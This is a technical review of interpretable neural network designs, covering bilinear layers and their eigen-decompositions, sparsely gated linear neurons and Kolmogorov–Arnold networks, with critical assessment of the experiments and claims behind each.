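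To detect the change, they compared versions of the network saved before and after the attack, using a similarity measure computed from the weights alone. The measure averages over all normally distributed inputs, including ones unlike any real image. Their score for how sharply the two groups of versions differ was 0.24, and it rose to 0.43 when they looked only at the weights for the digit 9. Comparing the networks' outputs on clean images gave only 0.09. The method therefore pointed to the affected class without knowledge of the trigger. But it needs versions from before the attack, which someone given only the finished network would not have, and it does not reveal what the trigger looks like.

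### A maze-solving agent

Bilinear layers have also been used in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) started from a simplified version of IMPALA, a convolutional network for playing video games. Its convolutional layers slide small filters across an image, applying the same weights at every position. The researchers replaced each filter and its ReLU with two filters whose outputs are multiplied together, so each output is again a sum of products of pairs of inputs. They called the eigenvectors of these layers eigenfilters.

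The bilinear agent did as well as the ReLU agent on four simple games, and sometimes better. In one game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. When the researchers kept only the top eigenvector for each action in the last bilinear layer, the agent still solved nearly 100% of mazes, although many other eigenvalues were also large.

The agent also recovered its full performance when the researchers kept two eigenfilters for each output channel of the convolutional layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Each channel multiplies just two filters, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping two removes nothing. Success in the maze is also a weak test, because the agent still reached the cheese, in more steps, with the last convolutional layer disabled entirely.

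To study the layers in between, where no output direction is given, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the network's activations to detect cheese at one position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They then decomposed the preceding bilinear layer along the probe's most important direction, which accounted for 30% of the probe's variance. The top positive eigenfilter responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese, and the top negative one subtracted the other patterns, so together they formed a cheese detector.

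The weights show how the layer builds this detector, but the researchers needed labeled mazes to find it. They found the eigenfilters very hard to interpret without data, and even the images that activated an eigenvector most strongly were usually uninformative.

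## Bilinear layers in language models: circuits, cost and depth

A layer in the middle of a language model has no predefined output directions like the classes of an image classifier, and its inputs can't be shown as pictures. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders to find features in the inputs and outputs of such a layer, then used the layer's weights to work out how the input features combine into output features.

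### A circuit that reverses sentiment

Their main example comes from a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters that they trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language for small children. They used one autoencoder to describe the vectors entering an MLP layer and another to describe the layer's output. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features and kept only the 30 most active for each token.

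The direction that the second autoencoder uses to detect an output feature gives an interaction matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of input features interacts. The 2,048 input features form about 2.1 million pairs, but only 30 features are active at a time, so at most 465 pairs can contribute to any one output.

Pearce and colleagues looked at two output features in layer 4 that respond to negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the probability of words like "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other raises that of words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. The researchers call the first one the "not-good" feature, apparently because it promotes "good" after "not".

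Two kinds of input feature activate it, those that respond to negations and those that make negative words more likely. Neither kind has much effect alone, but the interactions between the two are strongly positive, as in an AND gate. So if a story has made "bad" the likely next word and the current token is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards "good". An input feature that promotes positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction.

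The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. To see how they produce an AND gate, suppose that negative sentiment and negation are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the two eigenvectors are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. This is tidier than the real circuit, but it gives the right pattern:

| Input | Term for 0.62 | Term for −0.66 | Total |
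|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment only | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negation only | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negative sentiment and negation | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Positive sentiment and negation | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

The two terms cancel when only one input is present, as with the AND neuron earlier. In the last row, positive sentiment is the negative-sentiment direction with its sign reversed, so only the negative eigenvector responds.

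Pearce and colleagues also checked the geometry against directions that did not come from the autoencoders. The difference between the output directions for "bad" and "good" aligned with the sentiment features, and the layer's input for a text beginning with "not" aligned with the negation features. This agreement makes it less likely that they had misread the features' labels.

The two eigenvectors capture only part of the feature's behavior. Their combined output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 for large activations. With the best rescaling, it therefore explains about 44% of the variance in the activation, and 58% for large activations. The researchers did not report testing whether the model stopped reversing sentiment when the two eigenvectors were removed. They also say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it doesn't show how often the method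 succeeds.

### How many eigenvectors a language feature needs

Pearce and colleagues tested more systematically how well a few eigenvectors could approximate the output features. They used the TinyStories model and two larger models with 12 and 16 layers (162 million and 335 million parameters), which they trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset. In each model they examined a layer about two thirds of the way through.

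The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector per feature and rose steadily with more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Low correlations occurred almost only among features with weak activations.

These results are surprisingly good for matrices with hundreds of eigenvectors. But a correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and the researchers counted only inputs on which the feature was active because, they said, noise dominates the values on other inputs. The test therefore does not penalise false alarms, where the two eigenvectors predict a strong activation but the feature is off. Anyone using the eigenvectors to describe the feature would need to know how often that happens.

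### How much depends on the autoencoder

In an appendix, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of one layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. They then approximated the features of each with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
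| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" is the share of the layer's contribution to the model's performance that remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output. Loss recovered and reconstruction error each changed by only about 10%, while the mean correlation more than tripled and was still rising at the last doubling.

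The bilinear layer was the same in all five cases, so the whole increase came from the choice of output directions. One plausible explanation is that a poorly trained autoencoder finds blends of features. If two features need two eigenvectors each, the interaction matrix for a direction halfway between them may need four. The correlations fit this explanation, since the features in autoencoders with little training split into a low-correlation group and a high-correlation group, and longer training removed the split.

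If this explanation is right, the result partly supports the method, because the simple matrices appear when the directions are good. It also shows that the correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder. The mean correlation for the fifth autoencoder was twice that for the second, but reconstruction error alone would have given a researcher little reason to prefer it. Even after the longest training, the mean for two eigenvectors was 0.59, below the 0.65 that the main test found for one. This may be because the autoencoders in the appendix had 16 features per dimension, whereas those in the main language experiments had four.

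In the language model circuits that Pearce and colleagues describe, only the interactions between features come from the weights alone. The autoencoders learned both the output directions and the input features from data, and the researchers named the features by reading texts that activated them. Their claim in the abstract that they identify small language model circuits "directly from the weights alone" is therefore too strong.

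This dependence on data matters most for behavior that the data does not trigger. Each autoencoder in the main experiments was trained on about 150 million tokens. If none of those tokens triggered some behavior of the model, nothing in training would have led the autoencoder to learn a direction for it, and an analyst working through the features would never compute the relevant matrix. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

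### Quadratic features for ordinary models

Both autoencoders in these experiments describe a feature as a single direction. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), by Dooms, Gauderis and two colleagues, replaces each direction with a quadratic function xᵀWx, which makes the autoencoder itself a bilinear layer. The method needs no change to the model under study, and the researchers applied it to the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model.

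A quadratic function can describe shapes that a single direction can't. If a model stores something cyclical as points around a circle, an ordinary autoencoder has to use several directions to cover the circle. One quadratic feature can cover all of it, because the function x₁² + x₂² measures the squared distance from the center in the circle's plane. The eigenvectors of the function's matrix identify that plane.

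The researchers compared three versions. In the most restricted, each feature is a single squared direction. In the middle version, which they call composite, each feature combines a small selection of squared directions from a shared pool. The third version has no such restriction. In every layer they tested, the unrestricted version reconstructed the activations best, followed by the composite version and then the single squares.

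The composite version seems the most useful for reading a model. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most of its features well, while the unrestricted features spread over many more. One composite feature responded positively to "for instance" and "for example" and negatively to "for" in other contexts. Another arranged occurrences of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. These examples were hand-picked, and the researchers have not yet tested whether changing such a feature changes the model's output.

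The researchers trained autoencoders that differed only in how strongly their training encouraged sparsity. Individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the overall space they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. If the same is true of the autoencoders in the bilinear experiments, different training settings could produce different circuits for the same layer, each exact for its own directions.

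### The cost of removing the gate

To measure what bilinear layers cost in capability, Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories and varied only the MLP layer. ReGLU is a gated layer with a ReLU on one side. The final losses were:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

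When trained on the same data, the bilinear model's final loss was 0.016 higher than the SwiGLU model's, similar to the gap of 0.012 in Shazeer's original comparison. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's final loss. With the same training time, the difference almost vanished, because a bilinear layer has no activation function to compute and so processes more data per hour.

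The second result is less certain than the first. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code, which merges several steps into one, could change it. A company that trains large models would use such code, so its bilinear models might have a smaller speed advantage. The 6% is probably the better guide to what the company would lose.

Since most existing models use SwiGLU, a way to convert them would also be useful. SwiGLU's activation function belongs to a family with an adjustable parameter β:

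Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz) = z/2 + βz²/4 − β³z⁴/48 + …

SwiGLU normally has β = 1. As β approaches 0, the higher powers of z disappear and only z/2 remains, so the layer becomes bilinear up to a factor of one half. One can therefore lower β gradually while training continues, giving the other weights time to adjust. At β = 0.5, for example, the z² term is half its original size and the z⁴ term is an eighth.

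Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data with β unchanged, which makes its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking when they stopped.

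The conversion took little compute. The researchers used one graphics processor and 400 million tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. They had tried only one schedule and expected to improve on it. But the difference of 0.05 is three times the gap between the small models they trained from scratch. They also did not look for circuits in the converted model, so the experiment shows that conversion is possible at this size, but not that the resulting weights are as easy to read as those of a model that was bilinear from the start.

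### Why stacking layers makes the weights harder to read

The negation circuit lies within a single layer. With more than one layer, the computation is no longer a sum of products of pairs. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)², the AND and XOR gates from earlier, and a neuron in the second layer multiplies them:

h₁h₂ = x₁³x₂ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₁x₂³

Each term is now a product of four inputs. A third layer would multiply two such expressions and give products of eight. In general, Dooms and colleagues point out, a stack of L bilinear layers can contain products of up to 2ᴸ inputs. The number of possible terms grows even faster. For 512 inputs and a single output, the highest-degree terms alone number:

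| Layers | Inputs per product | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,328 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

Three 2,048-neuron layers have only about 9.4 million weights in total, and these determine every term. An analyst can't write out the terms but may be able to answer questions about them by working with the weights.

For instance, one can measure how similar two neurons are without writing out their matrices. If one neuron has the matrix wvᵀ and the other w′v′ᵀ, then multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives

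(w·w′)(v·v′)

With 512 inputs, this replaces a sum over 262,144 entries with two dot products of 512 numbers each. The next layer's neurons take these neurons as inputs, so their similarities can be computed in the same way from the similarities in this layer. Computation therefore grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially.

Dooms and colleagues use this idea in the method that they tested on photographs of house numbers. It has three steps:

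1. Starting from the input, they rewrite each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally scaled, and move whatever is left over into the next layer. The network still computes the same function.
2. At each point between two layers, they compute a matrix that measures how much every direction there contributes to the output of the whole network. Its eigenvectors give a ranking of directions.
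3. They remove the directions at the bottom of the ranking.

The time that the method needs grows with the fourth power of a layer's width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 16. The guarantee on the error also weakens with depth. To keep the relative error of the whole network below ε, the share of the squared size that one may discard at each point is

ε² / (2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1)

For an error of 1%, the formula allows discarding about 7 parts in a million with three layers and less than one part in a billion with 16. These figures cover the worst case, so in practice one could probably discard much more. The formula limits the error in the network's multiplied-out weights, but the researchers left a limit on the loss for future work.

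### Making the whole transformer multiplicative

LayerNorm's division and the softmax in attention still obstruct this kind of analysis in a transformer with bilinear MLP layers. Pearce and colleagues replaced only the MLP layers in their language models, so they could analyze one layer at a time but not multiply the weights through several blocks.

Dooms and colleagues' image classifier has a normalization step that divides by a single average for the whole dataset. This average is constant after training, so it can be merged into the neighboring weights.

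Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use bilinear attention to avoid the softmax. Ordinary attention computes a score for each pair of positions from the product of two vectors, then applies a softmax. Bilinear attention computes two such scores with different weights and multiplies them. Each score contains products of two inputs, so the attention pattern contains products of four, and applying the pattern to the information that a head copies gives products of five. Two of these layers in a row give products of 25 inputs.

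In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Logan Riggs tested this larger change by training several models with 500 million parameters on FineWeb. The version with multiplicative layers needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Because of several caveats, he estimated that the true difference was between 15% worse and 10% better.

This is encouraging, because the penalty for changing both attention and the MLP layers seems to be about the same as the one Pearce and colleagues measured for the MLP layers alone. Still, the range is wide enough to include a substantial penalty. Riggs also works on this type of network, and an independent replication at a larger scale would be more convincing. Both comparisons used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones and measured loss rather than performance on particular tasks.

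Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention on The Pile, a large collection of text. They saved 101 versions during training and compared them using the weight-based similarity measure that had detected the backdoor in an image classifier. This measure equals 1 only if two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. By this measure, training had several phases with sharp transitions between them. The other measures they tried, including comparisons of the model's outputs on real text, separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

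A separate record of how well the model had learned short word sequences also showed that it kept changing through most of training, so the extra phases are probably real. But the measure only detects that the network has changed, not what it has learned, and the researchers say that they demonstrated detection more thoroughly than tracing a change to particular components. They argue that even if multiplicative networks never match standard ones, these networks would be useful for testing interpretability methods, because one can check the results exactly.

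### Sparsely gated linear neurons

All the designs so far perform worse than standard layers or, at best, match them. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) reports a layer that also has no activation function on its neurons but performs better than standard layers for the same amount of computation. It is an extreme form of mixture-of-experts in which each expert is a single neuron and each token uses only a tiny fraction of the experts.

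For an input z, a gating network gives every neuron a score g and selects the neurons with the highest scores. If neuron i has input weights wᵢ and output weights oᵢ, the layer computes

output = sum over the selected neurons of gᵢ(wᵢ·z)oᵢ

The score gᵢ is a linear function of z, so each selected neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, as a bilinear neuron does. Unlike a bilinear layer, the layer as a whole is not one quadratic function, because different inputs may select different neurons. But as long as the selection stays the same, the output consists of products of pairs of inputs, and only the selected neurons contribute to them.

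The layer has 16 parallel channels, each of which selects 8 neurons, so 128 neurons are active for each token. In the version with 1.2 billion parameters, each channel selects from 5,776 neurons. Scoring them all individually would take a lot of computation, so the gating network computes two lists of 76 scores, and each combination of one entry from each list stands for one neuron. It can then find the best 8 combinations without calculating all 5,776. In Schug's largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers.

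Schug compared five layers: a standard GeLU layer, SwiGLU, an ordinary mixture of experts, PEER (an earlier design with single-neuron experts) and the new layer. He trained models of several sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, at four fixed levels of training compute, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The new layer improved perplexity across these levels.

He then added an activation function back to the neurons of the 1.2-billion-parameter model, at the largest budget. Perplexity rose from 18.2 to 20.6 with Swish, 20.8 with GeLU and 21.1 with ReLU. The smallest of these increases corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.13, so in this design an activation function makes the model considerably worse. Schug concludes that selecting the neurons provides enough nonlinearity by itself. He had chosen the learning rate and related settings on a SwiGLU model, so they are unlikely to have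 favored the new layer.

However, Schug's compute budgets are small. Training TinyLlama took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter and token, which is more than 3,000 times his largest budget. Training runs with the same number of operations can also take different amounts of time, because current processors multiply large, dense matrices much faster than they fetch scattered neurons from memory. Schug acknowledges that his results do not translate directly into hours of training.

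He examined readability in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. The 128 scores for a token determine which linear map the layer applies to it, so he used them as a fingerprint and compared fingerprints across tokens. Punctuation marks formed clusters, as did the forms of "to be", and names were close to pronouns. For the word "dog" in a new story, the most similar fingerprints included those of other animals. For "wore", the nearest fingerprints were far away and had no obvious connection.

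Schug used simple facts from the stories, such as "The turtle was slow", to test whether the selection affects the model's predictions. He ran the model on the beginning of one sentence but inserted the neuron scores from a sentence about a different noun. This moved the prediction towards the other noun's adjective, mostly when he replaced the scores at the noun and in all layers together. The effect was moderate, and he suggests this may be because the model also stores such facts elsewhere.

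These experiments involve running the model on many texts rather than reading its weights. They also include no comparison with an ordinary layer, whose activations might form similar clusters of names and punctuation. No one has yet computed interaction matrices for the selected neurons, although the design seems to allow it. For now, Schug has better evidence that the layer is efficient than that it is easier to understand.

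## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: the 2024 design and its claims

SoLU and bilinear layers keep the weight matrices of an MLP layer and change the operation between them. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) replace the weight matrices with learned functions of one variable, one for each connection, and the nodes only add up their inputs. A person can plot each function as a curve. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the design as an alternative to MLPs, mainly for small problems in science and mathematics.

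### The theorem and the 1989 objection

The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It states that one can build any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region from addition and continuous functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(s₂ₙ₊₁)

Each s is itself a sum of one-variable functions:

sᵢ = φᵢ₁(x₁) + φᵢ₂(x₂) + … + φᵢₙ(xₙ)

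With two variables, there are ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. In this representation, addition is the only operation needed to combine the variables. For example, multiplication of positive numbers reduces to addition because xy = exp(log x + log y).

Hecht-Nielsen had proposed using the theorem for neural networks. It seems to make learning much easier, since a program would only have to learn curves. *Representation Properties of Networks* (Girosi and Poggio, 1989) objected that the theorem was irrelevant to learning. *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kurková, 1991) explains that one of Girosi and Poggio's two main reasons was that the inner functions are highly irregular and can even be fractal, with new wiggles at every magnification. A learning program has to guess a function's values between examples, which is hopeless for such a curve. Requiring the functions to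 be smooth doesn't help, because the theorem is then false.

Kurková replied that a network only needs to approximate the target. She proved a version of the theorem in which combinations of sigmoids approximate each one-variable function as closely as one likes. This made the theorem relevant to ordinary networks. But a close approximation to a fractal curve is still full of wiggles, so it wouldn't help anyone who wants to read the curves.

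Liu and colleagues have a different reply. The theorem covers every continuous function, including very strange ones, but most functions in science are smooth and combine a few simple steps. For such functions, they argue, a network with more layers than the theorem uses may need only smooth curves. Their example is

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

This function has three steps. The first squares the inputs and adds the squares in pairs, the second takes the sine of each sum and adds the results, and the third applies the exponential. Three layers can therefore compute it with smooth curves.

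In the ICLR conference version of *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a close variant of the function. A three-layer KAN learned smooth curves, while a two-layer KAN with nine hidden nodes, the shape the theorem prescribes for four inputs, learned wildly oscillating curves and had a higher error. The result supports the reply but also shows that the old objection still applies when the network has too few layers.

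The researchers know of no theorem that covers deeper networks. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees that a representation exists, but not that it is smooth. A deep KAN may find a smooth representation, but none is guaranteed to exist.

### A layer made of curves

An MLP layer applies the same fixed activation function at every node. A KAN layer instead learns a separate function for each connection, called an edge function, and output j is their sum:

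yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + φⱼ₃(x₃) + …

A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six edge functions. Stacking layers gives a deep network, whose shape is written as a list of layer sizes. For example, a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output.

If we move a ReLU from a node to its outgoing connections, each connection computes wⱼᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ), so an MLP is a KAN in which all the curves leaving a node have the same shape and differ only in scale. In the conference version of the paper, Liu and colleagues accept as reasonable the criticism that KANs can be rewritten as MLPs and vice versa.

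Learned activation functions were not new either. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) notes that MLPs can have them too and that earlier researchers had already used both the theorem and spline activations in neural networks. Liu and colleagues describe their contribution as extending the theorem's two-layer network to any width and depth and training it with modern methods.

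Each edge function has two parts:

φ(x) = w₁ · SiLU(x) + w₂ · spline(x)

SiLU(x) is x · sigmoid(x), the same function that SwiGLU uses. The spline starts near zero, so each edge begins training as a scaled SiLU and then bends into the shape it needs. The spline itself is a weighted sum of fixed bumps called B-splines:

spline(x) = c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + c₃B₃(x) + …

The bumps sit on a grid that divides the input range into G equal intervals, where G is called the grid size. Liu and colleagues use cubic splines, so each bump covers at most four neighbouring intervals and the curve needs G + 3 bumps. With G = 5 on the range from −1 to 1, the grid points are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and training adjusts eight coefficients, one per bump. Changing one coefficient bends the curve only near its bump. If the inputs to an edge drift outside the range during training, the program stretches the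 grid to cover them.

An edge therefore has about G + 3 parameters where an MLP connection has one. A KAN with L layers of N nodes has roughly

N² · L · (G + 3)

parameters, compared with N² · L for an MLP of the same shape. At G = 5, this makes the KAN eight times as large. Liu and colleagues expect to save parameters overall because a KAN can often have far fewer nodes.

### Refining the grid

Replacing the coarse grid with a finer one also enlarges a trained network. The program chooses new coefficients that make the new curve match the old one as closely as possible (a least-squares fit), then continues training. Enlarging an MLP usually means training a new one from scratch.

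Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on 1,000 examples, raising the number of grid intervals, G, in steps from 3 to 1,000. The training error dropped sharply at almost every step, but the error on new data fell at first and then rose. They expected this rise to begin when the network had as many parameters as training examples. The network has 15 edges with about G parameters each, so they predicted a turning point at G = 67. The error on new data was actually lowest at around G = 50.

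They also proved how fast the error can fall. If the target has a representation with smooth enough edge functions, then cubic splines can approximate it with an error of at most

C / G⁴

where C doesn't depend on G. Doubling the grid size thus cuts the bound to a sixteenth, however many inputs there are. By contrast, a single spline over ten variables at once, with five intervals for each, would need a grid of almost 10 million cells. A KAN avoids this because it only ever fits curves in one variable.

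In their experiment, the error fell more slowly, roughly as 1/G³, probably because errors were larger near the edges of the range. The theorem also assumes that a smooth representation exists, and C depends on that representation. The conference version calls this a strong assumption and warns against expecting the same rate in all machine learning applications.

### From a trained network to a formula

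The edge functions are only useful to a reader if there are few of them. Liu and colleagues therefore simplify the network in four steps:

1. They train it with a penalty on the size of the edge functions, where size means the average absolute output over the training data. This alone left too many edges active, so they added a second penalty, the entropy of the sizes. Two edges of size 1 have the same total as one edge of size 2 and one of size 0, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The network therefore favors using fewer edges.
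2. They remove every hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing edge function has a size below 0.01.
3. They compare each remaining curve with known functions such as sine, logarithm and square. The match allows for stretching and shifting, so for a candidate f, the program looks for the numbers a, b, c and d that bring c · f(ax + b) + d closest to the curve.
4. They replace the curves with the chosen functions and train again, adjusting only these constants.

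Their worked example uses data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²). An imaginary user, Alice, has the data but not the formula. She starts with a [2, 5, 1] KAN, which has 15 edges. After training with the penalties, four of the five hidden nodes appear useless, and pruning removes them. The remaining [2, 1, 1] network has three edges:

| Edge | Shape of the curve | Function chosen | After refitting |
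|---|---|---|---|
| x to hidden node | one full wave | sine | sin(3.14x) |
| y to hidden node | parabola | square | y² |
| hidden node to output | increasingly steep rise | exponential | exp(sum of the two) |

The final output is 1.0 · exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is the original formula with π rounded to two decimals.

The stretching and shifting in the third step is necessary because the scale and offset of each curve are arbitrary. The first two edges could also compute 2 sin(πx) + 3 and 2y², as long as the last one computes exp((z − 3)/2) from their sum z. Refitting also tests the guessed functions. If they are right, the error falls to the limit of numerical precision, whereas a wrong function would normally leave an error that no choice of constants removes. This test only works so well because the data has no noise.

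Whether training produces the simple network also depends on the settings. In the conference version, all five hidden nodes stayed active without a penalty. A weak penalty left two, which were almost identical apart from their sign, and it took a penalty 100 times stronger to leave just one. Some random starting points also gave larger networks than necessary.

Removing the weight matrices also seems to make the networks easier to read. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues kept ordinary weight matrices and put learned curves only on the nodes. These networks were much harder to read on the same toy problems, and the researchers suggest that the matrices leave the curves too much freedom.

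Symbolic regression is an alternative to this procedure that searches directly for a formula that fits the data. Liu and colleagues argue that it often fails without showing the user why, whereas a KAN always produces curves the user can inspect. A KAN can also learn a curve that isn't in the list of known functions, such as a Bessel function. But they report in the conference version that KANs came second to last on a symbolic regression benchmark, and they present the method as an interactive tool.

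### Fitting functions and equations

On five formulas with known smooth representations, the KANs' error fell at close to the predicted rate as they gained parameters, while the MLPs improved slowly and soon levelled off. These formulas favored KANs, because the researchers chose ones that a small KAN can represent and knew the right network shape in advance. In a later test on one of these formulas, KANs did better than MLPs with two or three layers but about the same with four.

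A fairer test used 15 special functions of two variables from mathematics and physics, for which nobody knew a suitable KAN shape. The best KAN had a lower test error on all 15 than the best MLP, by factors of 1.2 to about 330.

This advantage disappeared on 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. Liu and colleagues write that the two kinds of network did about equally well on average. By the errors they list, unpruned KANs beat MLPs on 13 equations and lost on 14. They suspect these equations are too simple for KANs to show an advantage.

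One of these equations adds two velocities u and v in special relativity, as fractions of the speed of light:

(u + v) / (1 + uv)

The researchers' own construction needed five layers, mostly to multiply and divide, but training found a KAN with only two. In hindsight, there is a shorter route:

(u + v) / (1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities add. Someone who didn't know the concept might discover it from the network's curves. The example also shows how a smaller network can be harder to read, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because it does the computation in fewer steps than a person would choose.

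They also trained networks to solve the Poisson equation, a differential equation. A KAN with about 100 parameters reached an error of 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an MLP with about 10,000. They note that the comparison may be unfair to the MLP, since the true solution was a short formula. In the conference version, they add that the result isn't an immediate real-world improvement and that it depended on grid refinement and a particular optimizer.

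With a more common optimizer and a fixed grid, the results on harder equations were mixed. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, a KAN reached a squared error of 0.0034 in 47 minutes. An MLP trained for the same number of steps did far worse, but one trained for ten times as many steps reached 0.0004 in 79 minutes.

The main drawback that the researchers report in the 2024 paper is slow training. They write that KANs usually take ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. One reason is that processors are fastest when they apply one function to many numbers, and every edge of a KAN has a different function. The researchers had not tried hard to make the code efficient, and they regard the slowness as an engineering problem.

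The slowdown was larger for networks of the same shape. On MNIST, a KAN with 100 hidden nodes and G = 5 took 436 seconds to train and reached 98.2% accuracy. The MLP took 8 seconds and reached 97.9%.

### Knots and electrons

The two case studies come from real research, but their answers were already known. The first concerns knots, closed loops that mathematicians classify by quantities that stay the same when the loop is deformed. In 2021, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained an MLP to predict one such quantity, the signature, from 17 others. They examined which inputs most affected the network's predictions and found an unexpected relationship, which mathematicians then turned into a theorem.

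Liu and colleagues repeated the prediction with a [17, 1, 14] KAN, which has 31 edges and about 200 parameters. It reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for DeepMind's MLP, which has about 300,000 parameters. A plot of the KAN, with weak edges faded out, showed that the signature depended mainly on one input and slightly on two others. DeepMind had found the same three inputs but ranked a different one first.

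However, DeepMind's network was much larger than the problem required, so the difference in size is little evidence about KANs. After the paper first appeared, another laboratory found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches 80%, and Liu and colleagues added this result to their paper.

They then looked for a formula in the three important quantities, λ, μᵣ and μᵢ. DeepMind's formula, which people had found, was

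λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²)

It predicts the signature with 83.1% accuracy. The most accurate formula from a KAN reached 84.0%, but it was a long nest of exponentials, sines and tangents. Only after the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials did they get something similar to DeepMind's formula:

4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²)

In a further experiment, the researchers trained 200 KANs to tell real knots from fake ones, without choosing a quantity to predict. They made the fakes by shuffling each quantity's values across the dataset, so to succeed, a network had to find a relationship that holds only for real knots. The networks found three such relationships, all already known, including one that is true by definition. The researchers write that they had "not discovered anything new yet".

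The second case study concerns electrons in a material with an irregular structure. Depending on their energy, they either stay trapped in one place or spread through the material. Liu and colleagues trained KANs on simulated data to find the boundary between the two cases in three models whose exact boundary physicists already knew. In one of them it is

αE + 2λ − 2 = 0

where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. The KAN was 99.0% accurate, with the formula

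1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

The researchers suggest that a user could delete the small terms and round the rest. If the equation is first scaled so that λ has the coefficient 2, this leaves 0.93αE + 2λ − 2.41, which rounds to the true formula. But if it is scaled so that αE has the coefficient 1, the constant becomes −2.59, which rounds to −3. Someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which rounded formula was right.

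In another model, the true boundary is E + eᵖ = λ cosh p, where p describes how quickly the coupling between distant sites weakens. Automatic matching gave an expression with about 20 constants and 97.1% accuracy. Replacing all the curves with straight lines and parabolas gave a much shorter formula with 95.4% accuracy. Neither was the true formula, which scores only 98.6% on this data.

Accuracy is therefore a weak guide to whether a formula is correct. The longest formula for knots was more accurate than DeepMind's. In the exp(sin(πx) + y²) example, users could identify the right formula because its error vanished. Otherwise, they must judge which functions are plausible, and here the users already knew the answer.

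### KAN 2.0 and multiplication

*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up from August of that year, changed the design because of a weakness in how KANs multiply. Trained on xy, a KAN without multiplication used two hidden nodes and the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

This is the same difference of two squares as in the eigendecomposition of the bilinear AND neuron. Every curve in the network is a straight line or a parabola, so each is easy to read, but the researchers found it "far from obvious" that the network was multiplying. A person who can read every curve may still not recognise what the whole network computes.

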